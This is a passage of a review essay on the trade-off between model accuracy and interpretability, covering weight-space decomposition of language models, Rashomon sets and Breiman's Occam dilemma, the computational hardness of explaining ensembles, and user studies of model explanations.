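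The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping only the components judged necessary raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for harmful ways to remove supposedly unneeded components. A short search found removals that did moderate damage, but a longer one found combinations that changed the output drastically, so some of these components evidently matter.

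Two of their tests bear on whether the decomposition is unique. When they allowed between half and four times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count), whereas comparable activation-based methods used nearly all the features available, however many there were. A more flexible decomposition thus did not simply split the model into finer pieces. But when they changed the random seed, the closest matches between components had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5 for both u and v, compared with 0.13 before training. The number of components is therefore more reproducible than the components themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many equally good decompositions may exist.

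The amount of computation required is another limit. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce it by decomposing only the parts of a network that handle chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language that styles web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation used for the published full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text. These results are good evidence that the components do what they seem to do, but only for the targeted inputs.

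### Comparing models of different sizes

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried weight decomposition on much larger models. They compared the method of Bushnaq and colleagues with their own. Their method uses a single sparse code both to reconstruct the model's activations and to switch weight components on and off, which ties each component to an activation feature. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four pieces of text that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

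| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters) | 57% | 22% |

On the two larger models, the older method did no better than chance or barely better. The newer method found describable components in the same matrices, so the older one failed at least partly because of how it decomposed them. Someone who had tried only the older method might have concluded that the weights of large models have no meaningful parts. The newer method's components were also more useful for editing. In Qwen 3, removing those linked to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as strongly as removing random components. For the older method, the ratio was 0.9.

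The first column falls slightly as the models grow, but this is weak evidence that size reduces interpretability. For this comparison, Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix in each model, and the three matrices had different roles and came from different depths. The comparison of sparse autoencoders has a similar weakness. A smaller proportion of features was shared in Llama 3 8B than in Pythia 160M, but the Llama autoencoder also had four times as many features. Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders overlap less even on the same language model.

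Gao and colleagues controlled size more carefully, and in their models a larger network with the same number of nonzero weights was easier to interpret. They have not managed to keep this advantage beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even a perfect decomposition would then have too many components for anyone to follow.

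## Whether accurate prediction needs a complex model

Large neural networks may always be too complicated for anyone to understand fully. This matters less when a model small enough to understand predicts equally well. Statisticians have argued for 25 years about how often such a model exists.

### Breiman's dilemma

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the pessimistic view a name, the "Occam dilemma". He held that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and that simple functions are rarely the most accurate. His main evidence compared decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a series of questions about the inputs, so a person can trace any prediction. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in each, and lets them vote. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while forests got an F and an A+. These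 are some of the error rates on data held back from training:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Another of Breiman's examples is less clear-cut. For 155 hepatitis patients with 19 recorded variables, logistic regression predicted survival wrongly in 17.4 per cent of cases and a random forest in 12.3 per cent. Logistic regression with just one variable, which he had identified using the forest, was wrong in 15.7 per cent. Reducing the logistic regression to one variable therefore removed about a third of the forest's advantage. He chose that variable using the same patients, so the 15.7 per cent figure is probably a little too low.

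He also observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one incident. Hydrologists call it equifinality. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and usually many of these have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with similar test errors.

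Breiman used this observation against statisticians who treated their best-fitting model as a description of nature. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the same observation undermines Breiman's Occam dilemma, because if many models predict equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into theorems. They define the Rashomon set of a model class as every model f whose training error L(f) is close to the lowest in the class:

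L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

With θ = 0.05 in a classification problem, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error rate is at most five percentage points higher than the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

The simplest version of their argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the larger class. If a fraction R of the larger class is good, meaning nearly as good as the best model in it, the chance that at least one of n simple models is good is about 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ. If R is 1 per cent, 460 simple models give a 99 per cent chance. A modeller who searches only the simple class will then find a good model, and is less likely to overfit because there are fewer models to choose from.

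The ratios they measured are far too small for this version of the argument to work. For decision trees of depth seven, they consider a ratio of about 10⁻³⁷ per cent large. A tree of that depth can have 128 leaves, which can be labelled yes or no in 3 × 10³⁸ ways, and nearly all of these predict badly. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models to have a 99 per cent chance of including a good one. Simple models are not a random sample, so the argument needs another reason to expect good ones among them.

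Their second version supplies one, with two premises. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close together must make similar errors. If both hold and the Rashomon set is wide enough, it contains simple models. The first premise is easy to satisfy for a curve that rises steadily from 0 to 1, since a step function with ten steps can stay within 0.05 of the curve. It is much harder to satisfy with many inputs. The paper cites a bound on the error of step functions that shrinks as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces and d the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many pieces, which is too many for anyone to read.

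The theorems also leave practical problems. The first version concerns errors on the whole population, so a modeller can't check its main assumption. Even when a simple model exists, finding it may take a lot of computation. A margin of five percentage points would also be a serious loss of accuracy in many uses.

### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and random noise then flips a fifth of the labels. Its error rate rises to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent. The variance of its error on a single case, e(1 − e) for an error rate e, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

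Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to error on new data. An analyst who notices this will restrict the model class, for instance to shallower trees, and a larger share of the models in the smaller class are good. The researchers found this increase in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation, which tests each model on data left out of training, favoured shallower trees.

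Noise also narrows the gaps between models directly. A second classifier that was wrong in 15 per cent of the original cases would now be wrong in 29 per cent, so it trails the first by three percentage points instead of five. If the noise comes from real chance in the outcome, three points is the actual difference in predictive accuracy. But if it comes from clerical errors in the labels, the second classifier is still five points worse at predicting the true labels.

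Breiman's table roughly fits this explanation. The forest gained little on diabetes, where even the best predictions were often wrong, and removed almost three quarters of the errors on letters, whose labels are rarely in doubt. The glass data are an exception, because the forest gained a lot there despite many errors. The argument also depends on the amount of data. In the bound that Semenova, Chen and colleagues derive, the effect of noise shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so a large enough dataset can support a complex model despite the noise.

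### Evidence from tabular data

Tabular data have one row per case and one column per named variable, such as age or income. Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, gave an early report that simple models were enough for such data in his comment on Breiman's paper. His model was a scorecard, which divides each characteristic into ranges, assigns points to each range and adds up the borrower's points. With 27 characteristics and 162 weights, it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Adding interactions between characteristics did not help.

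Hoadley's scorecard, however, was larger than a typical one, which had about 15 characteristics. It did better than a more traditional version, even on samples from one, two and three years later. He gave no accuracy figures, and Breiman replied that the case was an exception.

Rudin thinks simple models usually predict as well as complex ones on tabular data with noisy outcomes. When she and her colleagues predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. She suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and interpretability because his simple models were too simple. They were either linear models or trees built by his CART algorithm, which chooses one split at a time and does not search for the best tree overall.

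A broader comparison, by researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp, covered nearly 100 classification datasets on subjects such as medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70 per cent of them. That is good evidence against a general conflict between accuracy and explainability, but the more explainable model was less accurate on the other 30 or so datasets, and these counts don't measure by how much. The article recommends trying a simple model first and using it as a benchmark for complex ones, which seems right given these results.

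*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets and seven on 79 classification datasets. The choice of method mattered more in regression, where explainable boosting machines, which add up a curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best, while linear models were among the worst. In classification, most methods performed about equally well. The paper includes no black-box models, so it can't measure how their accuracy compares with that of interpretable models.

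These results support Rudin's point about linear models more than her point about trees. Trees optimized for sparsity had far fewer nodes than ordinary trees but were, if anything, slightly less accurate, and they took about 100 times as long to train. The grade of B that Breiman gave trees for prediction was therefore probably not due only to his algorithm.

### When conditions change

Most of these comparisons test models on data from the same source as the training data. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out when a linear model would do better somewhere else, such as a different hospital. Suppose that the outcome follows a linear part plus a curve g in the first hospital, and the same linear part plus a curve h in the second. A flexible model learns g and is off by h − g in the second hospital, while a linear model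 is off by h. The linear model has the lower squared error if

average of g·h < ½ × average of g²

If the curve keeps its shape but falls to 40 per cent of its original strength, the flexible model misses by 60 per cent of the original curve and the linear model by 40 per cent. If the curve falls only to 60 per cent, the flexible model is more accurate.

The result assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals and that the linear part does not change. Lin and colleagues stress that a linear model has no protection against a change in a linear relationship. In the benchmark of interpretable methods, penalized linear regression held up relatively well when the test outcomes came from a range missing from the training data. But explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression still ranked near the top, so flexibility still helped under this kind of change.

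### Additive models

Explainable boosting machines and Hoadley's scorecard both belong to the class of additive models:

y = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Each f can be any curve, or a step function in a scorecard. Every linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight lines, so the additive class is larger. A reader can still plot each curve and see how the prediction depends on that input. In Rudin's example, the risk that a released prisoner reoffends falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot show. Hoadley's 162 weights can likewise be drawn as 27 small charts. In these models, a larger class can improve predictions with little loss of readability, though only experiments with users can establish how well people understand the charts.

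Interactions between inputs limit the accuracy of additive models. If y = x₁x₂ and the two inputs are independent with mean zero, the best additive model predicts zero everywhere. The modeller can add a surface for each pair of inputs, but 20 inputs have 190 pairs. Explainable boosting machines ranked higher in the 2026 benchmark than in an earlier comparison, according to the benchmark because the earlier study did not allow interactions. Some of these models' accuracy may therefore come from interaction terms, which a curve for a single input cannot show.

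When inputs are correlated, the curves can imitate an interaction. Suppose again that y = x₁x₂, but the inputs are now normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best additive model is close to ½x₁² + ½x₂², and it explains 99 per cent of the variance of y. Its two U-shaped curves suggest that each input has an effect of its own, although x₁ has no effect when x₂ is zero. Hoadley suspected that some characteristics in his scorecard were acting as proxies for interactions in this way, which would explain why adding the interactions did not help.

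### Images, language and long sequences

Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems and accepts that large neural networks dominate computer vision and language. INSEAD Knowledge likewise makes exceptions for images, audio and video. A pixel means little on its own, so a model with one curve per pixel can be easy to plot but unable to recognize a chair.

Experts can sometimes turn such data into a table. In the 1970s, Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. He used chemical knowledge to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum, and a decision tree that chose among them was 95 per cent accurate. The tree could be fairly simple because the questions already drew on much of the relevant chemistry. For faces or ordinary speech, nobody has written a list of questions that works as well as a large network.

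Networks can also do better when the input is a long sequence. On the British rivers, an LSTM that used months of daily weather beat a calibrated river model. Sparse language models, whose small circuits make them easier to read, needed far more computation than dense ones of similar ability.

Some tasks with text are much closer to tabular problems. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, predicted star ratings from 40,000 Amazon reviews in four product categories, with equal numbers of each rating from one to five. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Averaging their results over the four categories gives:

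| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a list of emotional words | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 50.5% |
| Small neural network on word frequencies | 50.8% |
| BERT, a pre-trained language model | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies and BERT's rating | 55.4% |

With the same inputs, the neural network was hardly better than logistic regression. BERT did about four points better, but its developers had already trained it on other text, including product reviews, so its advantage reflects extra data as well as a larger model class. One input to the most accurate method in the table comes from a network with 184 million parameters, so that method is less simple than it looks. BERT is small and old by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best language models could do.

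The gaps are probably small because the ratings are noisy. Two customers can write nearly the same review and give different numbers of stars. But simple models are not always enough for noisy problems. Many words could follow the start of almost any sentence, yet large networks predict the next word far better than simple models do, because they have vast amounts of text to learn from. Rudin's claim that complex networks cannot make a difference on noisy problems is therefore too strong. It is more plausible for a table with a few thousand rows whose columns already have meanings.

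### Reading a coefficient in one of many good models

A model can be simple and accurate without its coefficients having a clear meaning. Hoadley's scorecard predicted well, but only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If none of the characteristics mattered, about eight weights would be significant by chance. As in the regression with many near-copies, the data determined the total score much more precisely than each characteristic's contribution to it.

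For linear models, Semenova and colleagues show in their 2019 paper that the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best-fitting coefficients, and that it becomes infinitely long if some inputs are exact combinations of others. To see what this means for a single coefficient, suppose that

y = 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + noise

where the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the inputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Among models whose mean squared error is within 1 per cent of the lowest, the coefficient of x₁ ranges from −0.03 to 0.43. One model says that x₁ hardly matters, while another gives it twice its true effect.

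A preference for simplicity makes this worse. In a model that uses only x₁, the coefficient is 0.39 and the error is 0.8 per cent above the lowest. A model that uses only x₂ does equally well. Both are easier to read than the true model, but each attributes almost the whole effect of x₁ and x₂ to one variable. Similarly, in the hepatitis data, two highly correlated variables could each replace the other in a forest.

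Part of this range comes from the 1 per cent margin, just as the choice of which fits to accept can create equifinality in river models. With 10,000 observations, a standard 95 per cent interval for the coefficient of x₁ would be about 0.16 to 0.24, but the range within the margin would not shrink. So the data may identify a coefficient even when many models predict well. However, a modeller who accepts slightly lower accuracy to get a more readable model may also be accepting a large change in the coefficients.

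One response is to examine many good models together. Rudin describes a method that repeatedly resamples the data, finds the good models each time and reports how much each variable's importance varies among them. This avoids relying on one arbitrary model, but a coefficient can be similar in every good model and still not represent a causal effect. In Rudin's example, past crimes help predict whether someone will offend again but do not cause the later crimes.

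## How hard complex models are to explain

Simple models do not always predict well enough, and many organisations already rely on complex ones. Someone then has to explain a complex model's predictions, but a computer may take too long to find an explanation, or people may misunderstand the one it finds.

### The smallest set of inputs that guarantees a prediction

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how the time a computer needs to answer a fixed question about a model grows with the model's size. One of their questions is how to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a given prediction. A set guarantees the prediction if the model gives the same answer whenever those inputs keep their values, whatever values the other inputs take.

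Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 5 points. A steady job is worth 5 points, owning a home 2, savings 2 and a clean payment record 1. For an applicant with all four, the job alone guarantees approval, even if everything else changes. The other three inputs together also guarantee approval, but only if none of them is dropped. A program that starts with all four inputs and drops them one at a time may drop the job first, stop at the other three and miss the smaller set.

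The lender's rule is a linear model, and for linear models the smallest set is easy to find. A program adds inputs to the set, starting with the one that secures the most points, until the total is high enough.

In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a given set of inputs guarantees the answer. A program follows every branch that the fixed inputs leave open and checks whether they all end in the same answer. Finding the smallest such set is harder, because it may be smaller than the list of questions on the applicant's path. For example, the first question might be about the applicant's job, with both branches then approving anyone who has savings. The path contains two questions, but savings alone guarantee approval. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the tree's size.

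An ensemble combines the votes of several models, as a random forest does with trees. For ensembles and neural networks, even checking a set can be hard. A single counterexample proves that a set fails, but proving that it works may require a search through a huge number of combinations of the other inputs. To find the smallest set, a program may have to repeat that search for many candidate sets, and theorists believe that this is harder still than an NP-complete problem. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time, and the other entries are the technical names for increasingly hard classes of problem:

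| Model | Check whether a set guarantees the prediction | Find the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | Fast | Fast |
| One decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees or of linear models | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Whether a decision tree or a linear model is easier to explain depends on the kind of explanation. One common kind, the Shapley value, divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the inputs are independent, a program can calculate Shapley values quickly for a decision tree. For a linear model that answers yes or no, the calculation is hard in the worst case because it involves counting how many combinations of inputs reach the threshold.

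### Two linear models

Combining simple models can make them much harder to explain. Bassan and colleagues prove that checking whether a set of inputs guarantees a prediction is coNP-complete for an ensemble of just two linear models. Finding the smallest such set reaches the highest level of difficulty in the table when the ensemble has five linear models.

The proof for two models uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to an exact target. Suppose each input represents whether one number from the list is included. One linear model outputs yes if the sum is at least the target, and the other outputs yes if it is at most the target. If the ensemble outputs yes only when both models do, it outputs yes only when the sum equals the target. To prove that the ensemble always outputs no, a program has to show that no selection adds up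 to the target, and a list of 50 numbers has more than 10¹⁵ selections.

Ensembles of only a few trees are easier to explain. Every input ends in one leaf of each tree, so a program can go through all the combinations of leaves. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations, which a computer can easily check, but 100 such trees have about 10¹⁵⁰. Bassan and colleagues show that ensembles of many models are hard to explain even when each model is tiny, and they recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice makes sense for computing explanations, but a person may find a very deep tree hard to read.

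### What the worst case leaves open

Under standard assumptions, these results rule out a method that is fast on every model of a given kind, but the models people actually train may still be easy to explain. Subset-sum, for instance, is hard only when the numbers have many digits. For two linear models with 50 inputs and whole-number weights between −100 and 100, a program can list every total the first model can reach and record the second model's best total for each. This takes about half a million small steps, which a laptop finishes almost at once. Rounding the weights can therefore remove the difficulty for two linear models, but it doesn't help with an ensemble of many linear models.

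SAT solvers, which are programs that search for values that satisfy a logical formula, can often solve large NP-complete problems in practice, and researchers have used them to explain tree ensembles. A user may also accept a set of inputs from which none can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists. For a fixed number of trees, a program can find such a set in polynomial time.

An explanation that is quick to compute can still be too long to use. In a linear model with 10,000 inputs, the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the prediction may contain thousands. The guarantee also has to hold for combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a newborn with a driving licence, so the set may be larger than anyone needs. Bassan and colleagues distinguish this computational interpretability from human understanding.

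### A limit on completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, ask how long an explanation has to be, however much time a computer has to find it. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output as precisely as anyone wants. Suppose an AI gives probability Q(y|x) to an output y for the input x, and e is a completely faithful explanation of what it does with x. They prove that

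−log₂ Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2·log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation and L is the largest number of bits needed for one character. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The constant c doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output. The first term is small if the AI gives a high probability to what actually happens, so its average measures how well the AI predicts.

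In the proof, anyone who has the explanation can calculate the AI's probabilities, and a standard code can then specify y in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithm on the left accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good predictions, a completely faithful explanation and an explanation that people can understand. They leave understanding undefined and assume only that nobody can understand an extremely long text.

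The limit is weak for a single output. A program can contain the output itself, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. The theorem therefore can't require an explanation of a 500-word answer to be much longer than the answer, and it requires almost no length for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The limit is stronger for an explanation of everything a model does, because we can treat thousands of diagnoses as one long output, and their combined complexity may be large.

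Complexity that comes from pure chance doesn't lengthen the explanation. A list of 1,000 coin flips usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But a model that gives every list the same probability also has a first term of 1,000 bits, and "a fair coin" explains that model completely. The explanation has to be long only if the AI predicts well by using many regularities that no short program captures. Suzuki and Wang can't calculate whether this is true of human language, but they suggest it is, since nobody could generate good text before large language models.

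The inequality does not include the number of parameters or the size of the model class. A network with billions of weights that had learned only to add two numbers could have a one-line explanation. The limit also applies to a model that people would call interpretable, if it predicts a complex environment well. The theorem covers only perfectly faithful explanations, so it leaves open whether an explanation that is right 99 per cent of the time could be much shorter.

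### Guessing what a model will predict

One way to measure how well people understand a model is to ask them to guess its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) used this method in the first of four experiments, which had 3,800 participants in total. In that first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all but a control group also saw a linear model's price predictions. The model used either two or eight of the facts, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

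People who could see the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see all eight coefficients of the larger model were the worst, and did worse than people who saw no coefficients. The worst group's average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's, for apartments that sold for an average of $1.2 million. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same pattern.

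Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, looked more closely at what slows people down. Their models were decision sets, lists of independent if-then rules. Participants used the rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so knowledge of real food or medicine could not help them. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed practice questions and did not pause too long.

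New concepts slowed people down most. For example, a list might define a condition such as "windy and laughing" and then use it in several rules. Each new concept added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each additional rule and about 2 for each additional item in a rule's conclusion. Repeating the same terms in more rules had no clear effect. None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed.

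People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they named it and defined it separately, which surprised the researchers. Naming a recurring concept usually shortens a description, so the shortest description of a model, which Gambhir and colleagues compare to interpretability, may not be the easiest to use. The result might change if the concepts were familiar or people had more practice.

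People also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one input would affect the outcome than to work out the outcome itself, and they made more mistakes. So someone who can follow a model's calculation for one case may still struggle to say what would have changed the outcome.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared simple models with a black box, a model whose workings the user cannot see. In their study, 168 people who worked in education used models that predict whether a Portuguese pupil will fail the final year of school, and 168 who worked in property used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one simple model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one random forest as the black box. Some saw the forest with diagrams from SHAP, a popular tool that estimates Shapley values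 for a single prediction.

Each participant then guessed how the model would classify one new pupil or house. Those who used a simple model did not do significantly better or worse than those who used the forest (p = 0.30 in both groups). They also did no better at naming the input that mattered most to the model overall (p = 0.09 in education and 0.11 in housing), and they rated the simple models as more confusing.

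Bell and colleagues take this as evidence that black boxes can be as explainable as simple models, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, so the test could have missed a real difference. Everyone also saw how important each input was to the model overall, which largely gave away the answer to the second question. The forest wasn't clearly more accurate, either. In both domains, one of the simple models was right as often as the forest among the quarter of cases that each model ranked as most likely to fail or to sell for a high price.

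### Spotting a model's mistakes

People may also want to understand a model to know when to ignore it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted a price of $1.5 million, which was almost certainly too high. The researchers expected people who could see the coefficients to notice the problem more easily.

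People who saw the coefficients instead corrected the prediction less than people who did not, and those who saw the two-input model's coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million. The apartment was invented, so there was no real price to compare with these estimates. People who saw the coefficients were also less accurate in estimating the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The control group, which had no model, gave the most accurate estimates for that apartment, though it did worse on ordinary ones.

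The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and visible coefficients no longer made a difference. In a fourth, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Visible coefficients again made people worse at correcting the error, but only when there was no warning. The warning also helped people correct the model in general. So the harm seems to come from where people direct their attention, and a simple change to the display can remove it.

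This helps to explain why the results of user studies seem to conflict. In the first experiment, seeing the two coefficients made people better at guessing the model's predictions but worse at noticing its mistake. If researchers had measured only one of these effects, their advice on whether to show the coefficients would have depended on which one they chose.

### Feeling informed

Other researchers have asked people how good an explanation seems. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, tested the common picture in which algorithms lie along a single curve, from accurate but opaque to inaccurate but clear. They trained five types of model to detect heart disease from a table of 13 measurements, and brain tumours from scans. Medical students then rated how well each model explained a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7.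 The heart study had 100 participants and the brain study 101. The table gives each model's accuracy and median rating:

| Model | Heart: accuracy | Heart: rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

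In both studies, the deep network was the most accurate model and had the lowest rating, which fits the usual view that more accurate models are harder to explain. The other models do not follow this pattern. Linear regression was the least accurate but had only a middling rating, and students preferred the forest to it. On the brain scans, the regression was right less often than always answering "no tumour", which would be right 55 per cent of the time.

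The ratings probably depend as much on the display as on the model. Herm and colleagues note that students did not see all 100 trees in the forest. The students therefore could not have judged from the display how hard the whole forest is to follow. The deep network was shown as an empty box with no explanation, so its low rating mostly reflects the display.

Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, found an inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. They studied cost experts at a German car maker, who estimated the cost of new products in tasks modelled on their real work. Gradient boosted regression, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, was the most accurate method. The experts considered it less explainable than linear regression or case-based reasoning, which estimates a cost from similar earlier products.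 They mostly preferred these two less accurate methods.

Explainability mattered more to the experts when a project was unpredictable, when the estimate covered a whole product, when its cost was far from the target, and early in development. Hammann and Wouters argue that people in these situations have more questions about an estimate and want to examine its basis. Cost experts also have to defend their numbers to engineers and managers, whereas the online participants didn't have to justify themselves to anyone. But two measures of how much the experts valued explainability gave different results, and the researchers advise caution with the indirect one. The study is good evidence of what these experts want from a model, but it doesn't show whether they would have spotted more errors with the simpler methods.

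People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from how closely they follow it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two coefficients reported confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely, even though everyone would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

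Most of these studies varied what people saw more than how complicated the model was. The hidden model in the apartment experiments was a linear regression, and users of Bell and colleagues' forest saw less detail than users of the tree. We therefore can't infer from the results how understanding declines as a model class grows. Much of the difficulty of understanding a model depends on how much of it the task requires a person to look at.

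### Explanations that satisfy without being faithful

The main objection to post-hoc explanations is that a good display could make people content with a model they have misunderstood. Herm and colleagues showed 98 medical students the same deep network for brain scans, with several kinds of added explanation. The median rating was 2 with no explanation and 6 when the display highlighted the area of the scan relevant to the prediction. The study did not test whether the students understood the network any better.

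Bell and colleagues cite more worrying cases. In one, staff who used a prediction system at work preferred getting explanations that made no sense to them over getting none. In another, explanations made users more confident but hardly improved their final decisions. Critics also object that SHAP and similar tools only approximate the model, and that someone could design a model to make these tools give misleading explanations.

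Even exact Shapley values can leave out what a user needs to know. As an invented example, take two models that predict a patient's risk from two yes-or-no tests, A and B, where each result is equally likely and the tests are independent:

| Test A | Test B | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 100% | 100% |
| Negative | Negative | 0% | 50% |
| Positive | Positive | 0% | 50% |
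| Negative | Positive | 100% | 0% |

The average risk is 50 per cent in both models. For a patient with a positive A and a negative B, the Shapley values are also the same, at 25 percentage points for each test. If both results were reversed, however, model 1 would still predict a risk of 100 per cent and model 2 would predict zero. The values are correct by the definition of a Shapley value, but a doctor who used them to guess the model's prediction for a different patient could be completely wrong.

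Suzuki and Wang's theorem offers a reply to this objection. If no short explanation of a good model in a complex environment can be completely faithful, it makes little sense to reject post-hoc explanations for being incomplete. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

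The reply rebuts the demand that explanations be complete, but it doesn't excuse false ones. An explanation can correctly identify a set of inputs that guarantees a loan approval without covering other applicants. A highlighted area on a brain scan is a false explanation if the network actually relied on something else, such as a mark left by the scanner. Neither explanation is completely faithful in the theorem's sense, but the highlighted area would also mislead a doctor about the patient being examined.

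Researchers can test many partial explanations. If the explanation is that one area of a scan produced the prediction, they can alter that area and see whether the prediction changes, then alter the rest of the scan and see whether it stays the same. Researchers apply similar tests to circuits inside networks. Proving that an explanation of an ensemble or network holds for every possible input may take too long, but a few thousand well-chosen tests can still show that a bad explanation is wrong.

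Rudin's alternative is to use a model simple enough to be its own explanation. The explanation is then faithful, and little is lost where a simple model predicts as well as a complex one. But people can still misread the model. In Bell and colleagues' housing study, the tree diagram described the decision tree completely and exactly. When asked which input mattered most, 30 of the 76 people who saw it chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the house's grade. They did worse on this question than users of any other model. Many had apparently picked the input at the top or bottom of the diagram, although the instructions had told them how important each input was.
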